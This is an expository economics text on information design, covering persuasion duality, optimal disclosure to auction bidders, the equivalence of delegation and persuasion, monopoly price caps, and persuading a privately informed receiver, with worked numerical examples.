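Suppose the government had guessed a cutoff of 0.1. The pooled mean would be 0.55, and the tangent to v at that mean has a height of −0.094 at m = 0.1, where v is 0.028. The price function therefore drops below the payoff at the cutoff and stays below it until m = 0.4, which means the government is pooling some states that it should reveal. Its average support with this cutoff is 0.518.

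With a cutoff of 1/2, the pooled mean is 3/4, and the tangent is 0.5625 at the cutoff, where v is only 0.5. The price function therefore jumps up at the cutoff, which a convex function can't do at an interior point. The government is revealing states that would be worth more to it in the pool. Average support is 0.516.

Neither extreme policy has a valid price function. If the government reveals nothing, the price function is the tangent to v at 1/2, which falls to −0.25 at m = 0, below the payoff of 0. If it reveals everything, the price function must equal v everywhere, but a price function must be convex and v isn't convex above 1/2.

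*The persuasion duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2024) shows how to compute prices from a proposed signal when the payoff has a continuous slope, so that a failed check rules out the signal and not just the prices. The sender lists the posterior means her signal would produce, draws the tangent to the payoff at each of them, and sets the price of each state equal to the height of the highest tangent there. Her signal is optimal if and only if these prices are nowhere below the payoff and each state's price lies on the tangent for the message assigned to that state.

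The maximum of several straight lines is always convex, so prices built this way always pass the convexity test. But if the cutoff is too high, some revealed states have prices above their payoffs. With a cutoff of 1/2, for example, the tangent at 3/4 gives state 0.4 a price of 0.45, while revealing that state yields support of only 0.352.

### Prices when the whole belief matters

Dworczak and Kolotilin extend the method to payoffs that depend on the receiver's entire belief. Each state has a price, and the price of a belief is the average of these prices, weighted by the belief's probabilities. The price of every belief must be at least the sender's payoff from that belief. The dual problem is to choose state prices that minimize the price of the prior, subject to this condition.

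They explain the dual with a story about a producer who owns a stock of raw materials, which are the states in the proportions given by the prior. Each belief is a recipe that uses up states in set proportions and earns an income. A wholesaler wants to buy the whole stock as cheaply as possible, at prices high enough that no recipe earns more than its ingredients would sell for. At the best prices, the wholesaler pays exactly what the producer could have earned, and the producer uses only recipes that break even. The prosecutor's prices are 0 for an innocent defendant and 2 for a guilty one. The ingredients for a belief of 0.5 in guilt then cost 1, the value of a conviction, and the whole stock costs 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

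These prices describe the straight line that touches the concave envelope at the prior. With more states, the price function is a supporting plane of the envelope, or the equivalent in dimensions too high to draw.

The story also explains why prices are convex when only the mean matters. A unit of state 1/2 is then worth the same in any recipe as a mixture of half a unit of state 0 and half a unit of state 1. If state 1/2 sold for more than the mixture, the producer could pass off the mixture as state 1/2, so the wholesaler would never offer such prices.

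Optimal prices always exist if there are finitely many states and each has a positive prior probability. With infinitely many states, they may not exist, because the supporting plane can be vertical, like the tangent to √x at x = 0. Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that optimal prices exist if the payoff is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a limit to how fast it can change with the belief. The government's payoff meets this condition because the slope of v is never more than 1.5. If the payoff is bounded and takes the higher value wherever it jumps, some feasible prices bring the upper limit as close as desired to the sender's best payoff, even when no optimal prices exist.

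## Choosing what bidders learn before an auction

A seller who decides what bidders learn before an auction can find her best signal by ironing, although a sender usually can't. Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions*, solved the seller's problem with online advertising in mind. A website's publisher auctions the chance to show an advertisement to a visitor, and it usually knows more about the visitor than the advertisers do. It can describe each visitor in detail or lump similar visitors together, so that advertisers bid based on the group's average value.

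In the model, N bidders have independent values from the same distribution, and none initially knows his own value. The seller chooses one signal for everyone, and each bidder privately receives a message about his own value alone. They then bid in a second-price auction with no reserve price. Each bidder's best bid is his posterior mean, so revenue is the second-highest posterior mean. The results also apply to first-price auctions and to all-pay auctions, in which losers also pay their bids, because both earn the same revenue on average.

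### Two bidders

With two bidders, the price is the lower of two posterior means. The lower of two numbers is never above their average, and posterior means average to the prior mean. No signal can therefore earn more than the prior mean, and a seller who reveals nothing earns exactly that. This holds for every distribution of values. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the averages are:

| | Revenue | Bidders' surplus | Total |
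|---|---|---|---|
| Bidders know their values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| They know their values, reserve price of 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| Bidders learn nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The seller earns more by telling bidders nothing than any auction could earn from informed bidders. The good then goes to a random bidder, so the winner's expected value falls from 2/3 to 1/2, but the seller collects the full 1/2.

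### Why ranks make the problem linear

With more bidders, some disclosure helps, because it makes the good more likely to go to someone who values it highly. To find the best signal, the seller might start from the distribution function G of posterior means. The probability that the second-highest posterior mean is at most x is

N G(x)ᴺ⁻¹ [1 − G(x)] + G(x)ᴺ.

Revenue depends on powers of G, so the price functions of the previous section, which require a payoff linear in G, don't apply.

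The difficulty appears in the two-bidder example if the seller tosses a separate coin for each bidder to decide whether to tell him his value. G is then the average of its versions under full disclosure and silence, but revenue is 19/48, less than the average revenue of 20/48. Revenue differs from the average because half the time one bidder knows his value and the other doesn't, which never happens under full disclosure or silence.

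Averaging the two quantile functions instead gives W(t) = t/2 + 1/4, which describes a signal whose posterior means are uniform between 1/4 and 3/4. The lower of two independent draws from this distribution averages 5/12, or 20/48, exactly halfway between the corresponding averages for the two original signals.

Quantile functions work because the rank of the second-highest bidder has the same distribution whatever the bidders have learned:

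S(t) = N tᴺ⁻¹(1 − t) + tᴺ

Revenue is therefore ∫₀¹ S′(t) W(t) dt, which is linear in W. The only constraint is that V majorizes W, so ironing applies, as Kleiner and colleagues point out.

### The excess-quality function

The seller now needs a curve to iron. For an allocation rule X with X(0) = 0, Bergemann and colleagues define *excess quality* as

e(t) = ∫ₜ¹ [X(s) − X(t)] ds.

This is the extra quality, or extra chance of winning, that everyone above rank t gets compared with the buyer at rank t. Average revenue per buyer is then

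e(0) W(0) + ∫₀¹ e(t) dW(t).

This is the revenue formula used for ironing, with W and e(t) in place of X and r(t). The seller now charges W(0) for every unit of quality, and each increase dW(t) is a surcharge on the quality above X(t).

In an auction that the highest bidder wins, X(t) = tᴺ⁻¹, and multiplying by the number of bidders gives

N e(t) = 1 − N tᴺ⁻¹ + (N − 1) tᴺ = 1 − S(t).

This is the probability that at least two bidders rank above t. In a second-price auction, the price can exceed W(t) only if there are two such bidders.

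The seller draws the concave envelope of this curve. She reveals values wherever the curve touches the envelope and pools each stretch of ranks where the curve lies below it. For five bidders, the curve is 1 − 5t⁴ + 4t⁵, which is concave up to rank 3/4 and convex after that. The envelope follows it up to some rank t\* and then runs straight to zero at rank 1. The straight part must be a tangent, so

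20t³(1 − t)² = 1 − 5t⁴ + 4t⁵.

Dividing both sides by (1 − t)² leaves 20t³ = 1 + 2t + 3t² + 4t³, whose solution is t\* ≈ 0.584. The best signal is upper censorship, in which bidders in the bottom 58% learn their values and the rest learn only that they are in the top 42%.

If values are uniform, at least two of the five bidders are in the top group 69% of the time. Those bidders all bid about 0.79, so the winner pays his full expected value for the good. Revenue averages 0.686, compared with 0.667 if bidders know their values and 0.672 if they know them and the seller sets the best reserve price.

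The gain is larger when a few bidders have much higher values than the rest. For V(t) = t⁴, the signal raises revenue from 0.278 to 0.326, which is slightly above the 0.324 that the best auction earns with informed bidders. Bergemann and colleagues note that the gain ranges from zero to an arbitrarily large multiple of full-disclosure revenue, depending on the distribution.

### Why only the number of bidders matters

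The cutoff rank is 0.584 in both examples, although the value at that rank is 0.58 in the first and 0.12 in the second. To see why the cutoff rank doesn't depend on the distribution, let v be the value at the cutoff rank t and m the average value in the pool. Suppose the seller lowers t by a small amount dt.

- With probability S′(t) dt, the second-highest bidder moves into the pool, and the price rises by m − v.
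- With probability 1 − S(t), the second-highest bidder was already in the pool. The new members lower its average, so the price falls by (m − v) dt / (1 − t).

At the best cutoff, the expected gain equals the expected loss. The factor m − v cancels, leaving S′(t)(1 − t) = 1 − S(t). The solution t depends only on the number of bidders, whereas the best reserve price depends only on the distribution of values.

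| Bidders | Cutoff rank | Average number in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.93 |
| Very many | close to 1 | 1.79 |

The pool contains about two bidders on average, regardless of how many take part. A bidder with a low value seldom wins, and when he does, a rival's value is usually close to his, so he keeps little surplus. A bidder with a very high value often wins by a wide margin. Pooling the top values closes that margin, and a pool of about two bidders is enough to do this without making the allocation much worse.

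Bergemann and colleagues find the same pattern when the seller has several identical goods and charges every winner the highest losing bid. The cutoff then depends on the number of goods as well as the number of bidders.

### When to reveal everything or nothing

A seller whose goods differ in quality can use the same curve. Suppose she gives better goods to buyers with higher expected values and the worst good is worthless. Let Q(t) be the quality of the good at rank t. The slope of the excess-quality curve is then −(1 − t)Q′(t), so the best choice of what buyers learn depends on whether (1 − t)Q′(t) rises or falls with rank.

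This quantity is the inverse of the *hazard rate* of quality. The hazard rate is the density of goods at a given quality divided by the share of goods that are better. If the hazard rate rises with quality, the curve is convex and the seller should reveal nothing. If the hazard rate falls, the curve is concave and she should reveal everything.

- If quality is uniform, Q(t) = t, the hazard rate rises, so silence is best. This is the same problem as the auction with two bidders.
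- If quality has an exponential distribution, the hazard rate is constant, and every signal earns the same revenue.
- If a few goods are far better than the rest, as with Q(t) = (1 − t)^(−1/2) − 1, the hazard rate falls. Matching the best goods with the right buyers is then worth more than the surplus that informed buyers keep.

An auction with three or more bidders fits neither case, because (1 − t)Q′(t) rises up to rank (N − 2)/(N − 1) and then falls. The seller therefore reveals only part of the information.

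### What bidders would choose

As the formulas for revenue and surplus showed, exchanging W and X turns one into the other, provided that either function starts at zero. Bergemann and colleagues use this *exchange symmetry* to find the signal that is best for bidders. Their combined surplus is

∫₀¹ N tᴺ⁻¹(1 − t) dW(t),

so the curve to iron is tᴺ⁻¹(1 − t). For five bidders, this is t⁴ − t⁵, which was the revenue curve for V(t) = t⁴ in the section on ironing. Its envelope is straight up to rank 3/4. A seller choosing an allocation could exclude the buyers on that stretch, but an information designer can't remove bidders, so she pools them. Bidders as a group do best if those in the bottom three-quarters learn only that, while the rest learn their exact values. This is *lower censorship*, and for N bidders the cutoff rank is (N − 2)/(N − 1).

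With uniform values, a bidder who is alone in the top quarter then pays 0.375, the average value in the pool. If everyone knew his own value, he would pay the highest of his four rivals' values, which averages 0.6. The results for five bidders are:

| What bidders learn | Revenue | Bidders' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Values below rank 0.58 (best for the seller) | 0.686 | 0.085 | 0.771 |
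| Values above rank 0.75 (best for bidders) | 0.548 | 0.226 | 0.774 |
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

These points lie on the boundary of the set of revenue and surplus pairs that signals can produce. To trace the boundary between the seller's and the bidders' best points, suppose a regulator counts each unit of bidders' surplus as b units of revenue. The regulator irons the seller's curve plus b times the bidders' curve. As b rises from 0 to 1/2, the seller's cutoff rises from 0.58 to 1. Full disclosure is best for every b from 1/2 to 1, so the boundary has a corner at the full-disclosure point. When b exceeds 1, the regulator pools the lowest values, and the top of that pool approaches rank 3/4 as b grows.

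An economist who doesn't know what the bidders have learned can use the boundary to find the range of possible outcomes. In this example, revenue must be between 0.486 and 0.686, and bidders' surplus can't exceed 0.226. Revenue is lowest if only the top sixteenth of bidders learn their values, which is worse for the seller than telling bidders nothing. These limits apply to signals that treat bidders alike and tell each one only about his own value.

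The symmetry also makes the hazard-rate test useful for rationing. Suppose people can show how much they want a good only by wasting effort, such as by queueing. Kleiner and colleagues show that if the hazard rate of their values is increasing, they are better off on average with a lottery. With one good and two people whose values are uniform, a lottery gives them a combined surplus of 1/2. If the good always goes to the person who wants it more, their combined surplus is 1/3 after subtracting the wasted effort.

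### The link to Yaari's preferences

In the standard theory of choice under risk, the value of a gamble is linear in probabilities but usually not in amounts of money. In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari proposed a theory in which the value is linear in amounts of money, but the weight on each outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes.

The auction seller's revenue, ∫₀¹ S′(t)W(t) dt, has Yaari's form, with weight S′(t) on rank t. She therefore chooses how risky to make the posterior mean as a sender with Yaari's preferences would. If S is concave, she is averse to risk, since low outcomes get the most weight. With two bidders, S(t) = 2t − t² is concave, so she removes all the risk by revealing nothing. With more bidders, S is convex at low ranks and concave at high ones, so she keeps the risk at low ranks and removes it at high ones.

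Jewitt and Quigley study senders with these preferences more generally in *Conjugate persuasion*. If the state has a continuous distribution, the best signal divides the possible states into intervals and either reveals or pools the states in each. They also find that senders should grade "on a curve", as the auction seller does when she gives the top 42% the same message, whatever their actual values.

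### Where the rule stops applying

The seller's rule assumes, among other things, that her signals treat all bidders alike. Bergemann and colleagues report that she can't gain by treating bidders differently when there are two or three of them, but they have no general result for more.

A reserve price gives the seller a reason to create a second pool. With five bidders, uniform values and a reserve of 1/2, she does best to pool values between 0.44 and 0.56, so that bidders in this pool expect their value to be exactly 1/2 and just meet the reserve. She still pools all values above 0.58 and reveals the rest. Revenue rises to 0.696.

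The rule also changes if bidders already know something about their values. *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* (2026) solves the case in which each bidder knows which of several intervals contains his value. If three bidders each know only whether their value is in the top quarter, the seller reveals values up to rank 3/8, pools those between 3/8 and 3/4, and tells bidders in the top quarter nothing more. If they knew nothing, she would start the pool at 1/4.

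The assumption that each message concerns only the recipient's own value matters much more. *Private Private Information in Second-Price Auction* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lets each message depend on everyone's values but still requires the messages to be independent of one another. In one example, two bidders have uniform values, and each receives a number between 1/2 and 1. The bidder with the higher value always gets the higher number, and his expected value given both numbers equals the lower number. If each bids his number, the winner therefore pays his expected value for the good. Revenue is 2/3, the most that any auction could produce, compared with 1/2 under the best signals about own values only. Bidders are willing to bid above their own posterior means because they win only when they have the higher value. Some are indifferent between several bids, but the seller can make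 every bidder strictly prefer the intended bid by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of revenue.

Bidders may also investigate for themselves. An art buyer who learns only that a painting is in the top group can pay for an appraisal. In *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (Tian 2026), each bidder chooses how much to spend on a chance of learning his exact value. Only bidders in the pool have a reason to spend anything, because the others already know their values. If bidders can't investigate, the expected revenue from three bidders with uniform values is 283/512, or about 0.553, under the best cutoff, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure. When they can, and the cost rises with the square of effort, Tian proves that no cutoff is optimal. The seller can earn more by splitting the top pool further, which changes how much bidders choose to find out. Tian doesn't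 identify the best signal for this case.

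## Restricting an agent's choices or restricting what he knows

The sellers in earlier sections used payments to keep buyers honest, but many designers can't pay or charge the people they want to influence. A company may let a division head set his own budget up to a limit, and a trade agreement may let a government choose any tariff below a cap. In both cases, the agent knows more than the designer, who can only decide which options to allow. Economists call this *delegation*. Bengt Holmström began its formal study in 1984.

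Giving an agent more options lets him make better use of what he knows, but it also lets him pursue his own aims. A sender faces a similar trade-off when she decides how much to reveal. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, proved that the two problems are equivalent, so a designer who can solve one can solve the other.

### The two problems

The 2019 draft of *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk, 2019) sets up both problems the same way. The state θ and the decision x are numbers between 0 and 1, and the state is uniformly distributed. The designer chooses a set Π of numbers between 0 and 1 that must include both 0 and 1.

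- In the delegation problem, the agent knows the state and picks a decision from Π.
- In the persuasion problem, the agent may pick any decision but doesn't know the state, and Π lists the boundaries between messages. If Π = {0, 1/3, 1}, he learns only whether the state is above 1/3. If Π contains a whole interval, he learns every state in it exactly.

These signals either reveal a state or pool it with its neighbours, as school grades and credit ratings do.

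The main assumptions concern the agent's marginal payoff, the rate at which his payoff changes as the decision rises. It must increase with the state, so that he wants higher decisions in higher states, and decrease with the decision, so that he has a single favourite decision in each state. If the designer bans his favourite, he takes either the nearest permitted decision below it or the nearest one above it. The designer's preferences can be almost anything, as long as her marginal payoff is continuous.

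Having to permit the two extreme decisions usually doesn't restrict the designer, because she can widen the range until nobody would choose them. The requirement is useful when there is an option she can't remove, such as the agent's right to walk away.

### The same payoffs give different outcomes

Despite the equivalence, limiting a given agent's options can have a different effect from limiting his information. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk show this with an agent who wants his decision x to match the state θ, with payoff −(θ − x)². If he learns only whether the state is above 1/3, he chooses the average state in each case, which is 1/6 or 2/3. If the designer instead lets him see the state but permits only the decisions 1/6 and 2/3, he picks whichever is closer to the state, so he switches at 5/12, halfway between them. The two methods lead to different decisions whenever the state is between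 1/3 and 5/12.

A designer can place the switch at 1/3 by persuasion but not by delegation. The reverse is true at 5/12, where persuasion fails because an agent who learned whether the state was above 5/12 would choose 5/24 or 17/24. To solve a delegation problem by persuasion, the designer has to construct a different persuasion problem, with its own states, decisions and payoffs.

### How states and decisions swap roles

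The construction goes through a third problem, in which the designer offers a menu of *cutoff tests*. Suppose a buyer gains s − t from buying a product, where s is its quality and t is the value of his best alternative. He knows t but not s, and both are uniform between 0 and 1. A test with cutoff y tells him only whether quality is at least y. The menu has cutoffs of 0, 1/3 and 1. He picks one test and buys if the product passes, so choosing 0 means always buying and choosing 1 means never buying. With a cutoff of y he expects to gain

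∫ᵧ¹ (s − t) ds.

His best cutoff is 0 if t is below 1/6, 1/3 if t is between 1/6 and 2/3, and 1 if t is above 2/3. This is a delegation problem in which t is the state, the cutoff is his decision and the menu is the set of permitted decisions.

Now suppose the designer drops the menu and announces to everyone whether quality is at least 1/3. Expected quality is 2/3 after good news and 1/6 after bad news. Buyers whose alternative is worth less than 1/6 buy in either case, those between 1/6 and 2/3 buy only after good news, and the rest never buy. Each buyer does what he did with the menu. This is a persuasion problem in which s is the state and the decision is the threshold for t below which people buy.

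| | State | Decision | Π | Result when Π = {0, 1/3, 1} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | t | Cutoff for s | Permitted cutoffs | 0 for t below 1/6, then 1/3, then 1 for t above 2/3 |
| Persuasion | s | Threshold for t | Boundaries between messages | 1/6 for s below 1/3, then 2/3 |

The two decision rules are inverses of each other, so one can draw either graph by swapping the axes of the other.

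The same reasoning gives the conversion formula. Under delegation, raising the cutoff past s means giving up the gain from buying at that quality. Under persuasion, raising the threshold past t adds the same gain. If U_D and U_P are the agent's payoffs in the two problems, with the state written first and the decision second, then

∂U_D(t, s)/∂s = −∂U_P(s, t)/∂t.

Adding up these marginal payoffs converts one problem into the other:

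U_P(s, x) = −∫₀ˣ [∂U_D(t, s)/∂s] dt

U_D(t, x) = ∫ₓ¹ [∂U_P(s, t)/∂t] ds

The same formulas convert the designer's payoffs. Her average payoff from any set Π then differs between the two problems only by a constant, so the same set is best in both.

An agent with payoff −(θ − x)² has a marginal payoff of 2(θ − x). The conversion leaves this unchanged but changes the designer's payoff. A designer who prefers decisions 0.1 above the agent's favourite under delegation becomes a sender who prefers decisions 0.1 below it.

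Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk also convert the prosecutor's problem into one of restricting the judge's choices. Defendants are ranked from 0 to 1, with the innocent below 0.7 and the guilty above, and the judge chooses a cutoff above which he convicts everyone. He prefers a cutoff of 0.7, while the prosecutor wants it as low as possible. She does best by permitting only 0, 0.4 and 1. Half of the defendants above 0.4 are innocent, so the judge is indifferent between convicting all of them and convicting nobody. If he chooses 0.4, the conviction rate is 60%, as before.

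### How far the equivalence extends

In the problems above, the designer can't randomise. The published paper also covers *stochastic* mechanisms, which can use lotteries over decisions in delegation and random messages in persuasion. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that the two problems are equivalent on the set of monotone stochastic mechanisms, in which higher states go with higher decisions. The equivalence between permitted sets and interval signals is a special case.

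In the linear case, they prove equivalence for all stochastic mechanisms, monotone or not. Delegation is linear if the agent's marginal payoff has the form b(θ) − c(x) and the designer's has the form d(θ) − c(x). In the converted problem, only the posterior mean of c(θ) matters, so the designer can test a set of permitted decisions with a price function, just as a sender tests a signal. Kleiner and colleagues add that with quadratic payoffs, an optimal mechanism needs at most one lottery for each gap between permitted decisions. These lotteries correspond to the two-message signals in persuasion.

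The equivalence can be used to predict how the best permitted set changes with the designer's bias or the distribution of the agent's types only if the converted problem's prior stays fixed when either changes. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (2022) points this out and constructs such a problem by extending Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk's argument.

### Regulating a monopolist

A monopolist sells 1 − x units at a price of x. Each unit costs him γ, which only he knows. The regulator wants to maximise total surplus, meaning his profit plus the consumers' gain:

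(x − γ)(1 − x) + ½(1 − x)²

David Baron and Roger Myerson solved a version of the regulator's problem with payments in 1982. Often, though, regulators can't pay or tax a firm, and then they can only decide which prices to allow. An unregulated monopolist with cost γ charges (1 + γ)/2, halfway between his cost and 1, the price at which nobody buys. The regulator would like him to charge γ.

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that with this demand curve and a single-peaked distribution of costs, the best policy is a price cap. Suppose, for example, that the density f of costs rises in a straight line from 0 at γ = 0 to 2 at γ = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at γ = 1. If the regulator can force the monopolist to operate at a loss, the best cap is 1/2. No monopolist would choose a price below that, so all of them charge 1/2, which is the average cost.

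A monopolist who can shut down has an option that the regulator can't remove. Shutting down is the same as charging 1, so she has to permit that price as well as those up to her cap c. If she lowers the cap slightly, firms with costs between 2c − 1 and c charge a price closer to their cost. But firms with costs just below c now shut down, and consumers lose the ½(1 − c)² that they gained from each of them. At the best cap, the gain equals the loss:

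∫ (c − γ) f(γ) dγ = ½(1 − c)² f(c), where the integral runs from 2c − 1 to c.

Substituting k = 1 − c gives 24k³ − 6k + 1 = 0, and the relevant solution gives a cap of about 0.63. Firms with costs below 0.26 choose their own price, those with costs between 0.26 and 0.63 charge the cap, and the rest shut down.

| Policy | Firms that shut down | Average total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 0% | 0.109 |
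| Cap of 0.5, firms must operate | 0% | 0.125 |
| Cap of 0.5, firms may shut down | 50% | 0.104 |
| Cap of 0.63, firms may shut down | 28% | 0.113 |

A regulator who ignored the possibility of exit and set a cap of 1/2 would do worse than by leaving the market alone. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk prove that the best cap is always higher when firms can leave, because exit destroys all of the surplus, whereas a firm that has to stay loses only part of it by charging a price further from its cost. They note that an earlier analysis by Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek left out the right to exit, so its optimal policy sometimes made firms operate at a loss.

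The converted persuasion problem shows why a cap is best. A producer decides which units to make before he knows the market price, which is uniform between 0 and 1. A unit that costs society γ costs him (1 + γ)/2, and γ has the same distribution across units as the monopolist's costs. A government agency decides what he learns about the price. He makes every unit that costs him no more than the price he expects, so he makes too few from society's point of view.

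The agency's payoff depends only on the expected price, and is S-shaped in that price if f has a single peak. The agency's best signal is therefore upper censorship, with a cutoff of 0.63. When the price is above the cutoff, the producer expects a price of 0.81 and makes the units with γ up to 0.63. These are 72% of units, the same as the share of monopolists who stay in business under the cap. The agency's average payoff is 0.113, equal to the regulator's.

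A cap helps in this example because very high costs are rare. If costs were uniformly distributed, every cap from 1/2 to 1 would give the same average surplus as no regulation, whether or not firms could leave. If costs were mostly very low or very high, the agency's payoff would be concave at first and then convex. For payoffs of that shape, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk find that the designer may do best to permit one low decision and a range of higher ones, with a gap between them.

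*Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy* (2025) also lets the regulator tax the firm, but not subsidise it. Doing nothing is more likely to be optimal if high costs are common, if she cares little about redistribution, or if demand responds so weakly to price that the firm's markup rises with its cost. Otherwise, under some simple conditions, the best policy is a "progressive price cap". The firm pays no tax if it charges less than a benchmark price, and above the benchmark it pays a tax that rises with its price.

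### Why the constraint is the one from persuasion

Delegation is a form of mechanism design, but its constraint set differs from an auction's. Kleiner and colleagues explain why, using an agent whose payoff from decision a is θa − a²/2. Let U(θ) be his payoff under some mechanism. U must be convex, because each lottery on offer gives him a payoff that is linear in θ, and he picks the one with the highest payoff. U also can't exceed θ²/2, his payoff from his favourite decision, a = θ.

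Any function U that meets these two conditions is achievable. By the same envelope argument as in a sale, its slope m = U′(θ) is the agent's average decision. A lottery with mean m and variance v gives him

θm − m²/2 − v/2,

so variance works like a fee. The designer sets v to whatever value makes this equal U(θ), and she only has to check that v isn't negative. The tangent to U at θ lies below U and therefore below the curve s²/2. At s = m, this says that U(θ) is at most θm − m²/2, so v is at least zero.

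A seller's payments can go in either direction, but the supply of goods limits her. The efficient rule therefore weakly majorizes every feasible allocation rule. In delegation, the agent's payoff can't exceed what he gets from his favourite decisions. The designer can assume, without loss of generality, that he gets his favourite at both ends of a wide enough range of states. Since U is never above θ²/2 in between, the area under his average decisions, measured from the left end to any state, is at most the area under his favourites. The two areas are equal over the whole range, so to the right of any state the area under his average decisions is at least as large as the area under his favourites. His decision rule therefore majorizes his favourites, the opposite of the direction in an auction. Pooling bidders makes an allocation rule flatter, whereas banning decisions makes the agent jump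 across the gap, so his decision rule becomes steeper there.

The distribution function of posterior means satisfies the same condition, since it must majorize the prior distribution function. In the buyer's problem, the delegated decision jumps from 0 to 1/3 at t = 1/6 and from 1/3 to 1 at t = 2/3. The posterior means under the announcement have this same distribution function, since they are 1/6 with probability 1/3 and 2/3 with probability 2/3. Ironing therefore fails for delegation for the same reason as for persuasion.

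The two problems match only when states and decisions are single numbers. Kleiner and colleagues report that with several dimensions, a delegating designer still chooses a convex function below a bound, but the bound is no longer equivalent to a majorization condition. A sender still chooses among mean-preserving contractions of the prior, so the two problems no longer have the same constraint set.

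## Disclosing information to someone with private information

In the delegation problem, a buyer who privately knew the value of his best alternative behaved the same way whether he picked from a menu of cutoff tests or heard one public announcement. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) proved that no menu of tests, cutoff or otherwise, can improve on a single public signal if the receiver has only two actions, payoffs are linear in the state, and nobody pays for information.

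### A campaign against smoking

In a draft of the paper (Kolotilin, Li and colleagues, 2015), a government that wants smokers to quit plans a campaign on the health risks of cigarettes and must decide whether to tell different smokers different things. Suppose the harm from smoking, ω, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A smoker's enjoyment, r, also lies between 0 and 1, and only he knows it. Quitting gives him ω − r, so he quits if the expected harm exceeds r.

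If it could observe r, it would advise a smoker with r = 0.8 to quit whenever the harm exceeds 0.6. The harm averages 0.8 in those cases, so he would be just willing to obey, and he would quit 40% of the time. It would advise a smoker with r = 0.6 to quit whenever the harm exceeds 0.2, and he would quit 80% of the time. Neither smoker would gain from the advice.

If the government has to ask, the second smoker will claim that his r is 0.8. He then quits only when the harm exceeds 0.6, for an expected gain of 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.08.

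### Quitting as a sale

Let q(s) be the probability that a smoker who reports s gets the advice to quit. Let p(s) be the harm he avoids on average, counting zero when he doesn't quit. If he obeys, his expected payoff is

p(s) − r q(s).

A supplier with cost r would have the same payoff if he sold with probability q(s) and received p(s) on average. The probability of acting therefore corresponds to the probability of trade, and the expected state when acting corresponds to the payment.

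As in delegation, the agent picks the highest of several straight lines, so his payoff U(r) is convex. Its slope is −q(r). A smoker with r = 1 gains nothing, so

U(r) = ∫ᵣ¹ q(s) ds.

This is the envelope formula from pricing, except that surplus builds up from the top because higher types are now the more reluctant ones.

A smoker with r = 0 always quits and gains 1/2 by avoiding the average harm. The area under q is therefore 1/2 for every campaign. If enjoyment is uniformly distributed, half of smokers quit on average, whatever the government discloses.

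If the smoker is willing to report truthfully, he is also willing to follow the advice. Ignoring it and always quitting gives him the same payoff as reporting 0, and never quitting gives him the same payoff as reporting 1. Doing the opposite of the advice can't be his best choice, because "quit" always indicates more harm than "don't quit". The designer therefore doesn't need separate constraints to rule out the double deviations that defeated the foundation's plan for farmers.

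### The attainable payoffs

If the government says nothing, smokers with r below 1/2 quit. If it reveals the harm exactly, each smoker quits when the harm exceeds his r. Their payoffs are

no disclosure: max(½ − r, 0)

full disclosure: ∫ᵣ¹ (ω − r) dω = (1 − r)²/2.

Every mechanism gives a convex U between these two curves, because a smoker can always ignore what he hears and can't do better than knowing the harm exactly. The converse also holds, and one public signal is enough to produce any such U. To find it, the government sets the distribution function of posterior means to

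H(r) = 1 + U′(r).

H is increasing because U is convex. The area under 1 − H to the right of r is U(r), which is at most the corresponding area under full disclosure, with equality at r = 0. H is therefore a mean-preserving contraction of the prior, so some signal has H as its distribution of posterior means. A smoker quits when the posterior mean exceeds his r, which happens with probability 1 − H(r) = q(r). Under this signal, every type has the same payoff and chance of quitting as under the original mechanism. A government that cares only about these two quantities therefore gains nothing by offering a menu instead of a single signal.

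### Turning a menu into one signal

Suppose the government offers a choice between two tests. One reveals whether the harm exceeds 0.4 and the other whether it exceeds 0.8. Smokers choose as follows:

| Enjoyment r | Choice | Chance of quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Quit without a test | 100% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Test at 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Test at 0.8 | 20% |
| Above 0.9 | Smoke without a test | 0% |

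The government can instead announce whether the harm is below 0.4, between 0.4 and 0.8, or above 0.8. The expected harm is then 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, and every smoker makes the same choice as he did with the menu.

Publishing the results of every test doesn't always lead to the same behavior as letting each smoker choose one test. Suppose the first test advises quitting when the harm is between 0.3 and 0.9, and the second when it is above 0.8. Smokers with r between 0.35 and 0.45 choose the first and quit 60% of the time. If they saw both results, they would also quit when the harm was above 0.9, and so would quit 70% of the time.

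A different signal reproduces the original outcome. It has one message for harm above 0.8, a second for harm between 0.25 and 0.65, and a third for everything else. The posterior means are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.35. A smoker with r = 0.4 quits after the first two messages, so he again quits 60% of the time and his expected gain is again 0.12. However, he quits in different states than before, which the theorem allows.

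### When upper censorship is best

Suppose the sender values each decision to act at 1 and gives the receiver's payoff a weight of ρ. If g is the density of types, integration by parts turns her average payoff into

½ g(0) + ∫₀¹ U(r) [g′(r) + ρ g(r)] dr.

The paper's 2016 draft (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues) compares this formula to Myerson's virtual values. The sender wants U to be high where the bracket is positive and low where it is negative. Upper censorship suits a bracket that changes from positive to negative, because it keeps U at its upper bound up to the cutoff, after which U falls in a straight line to zero.

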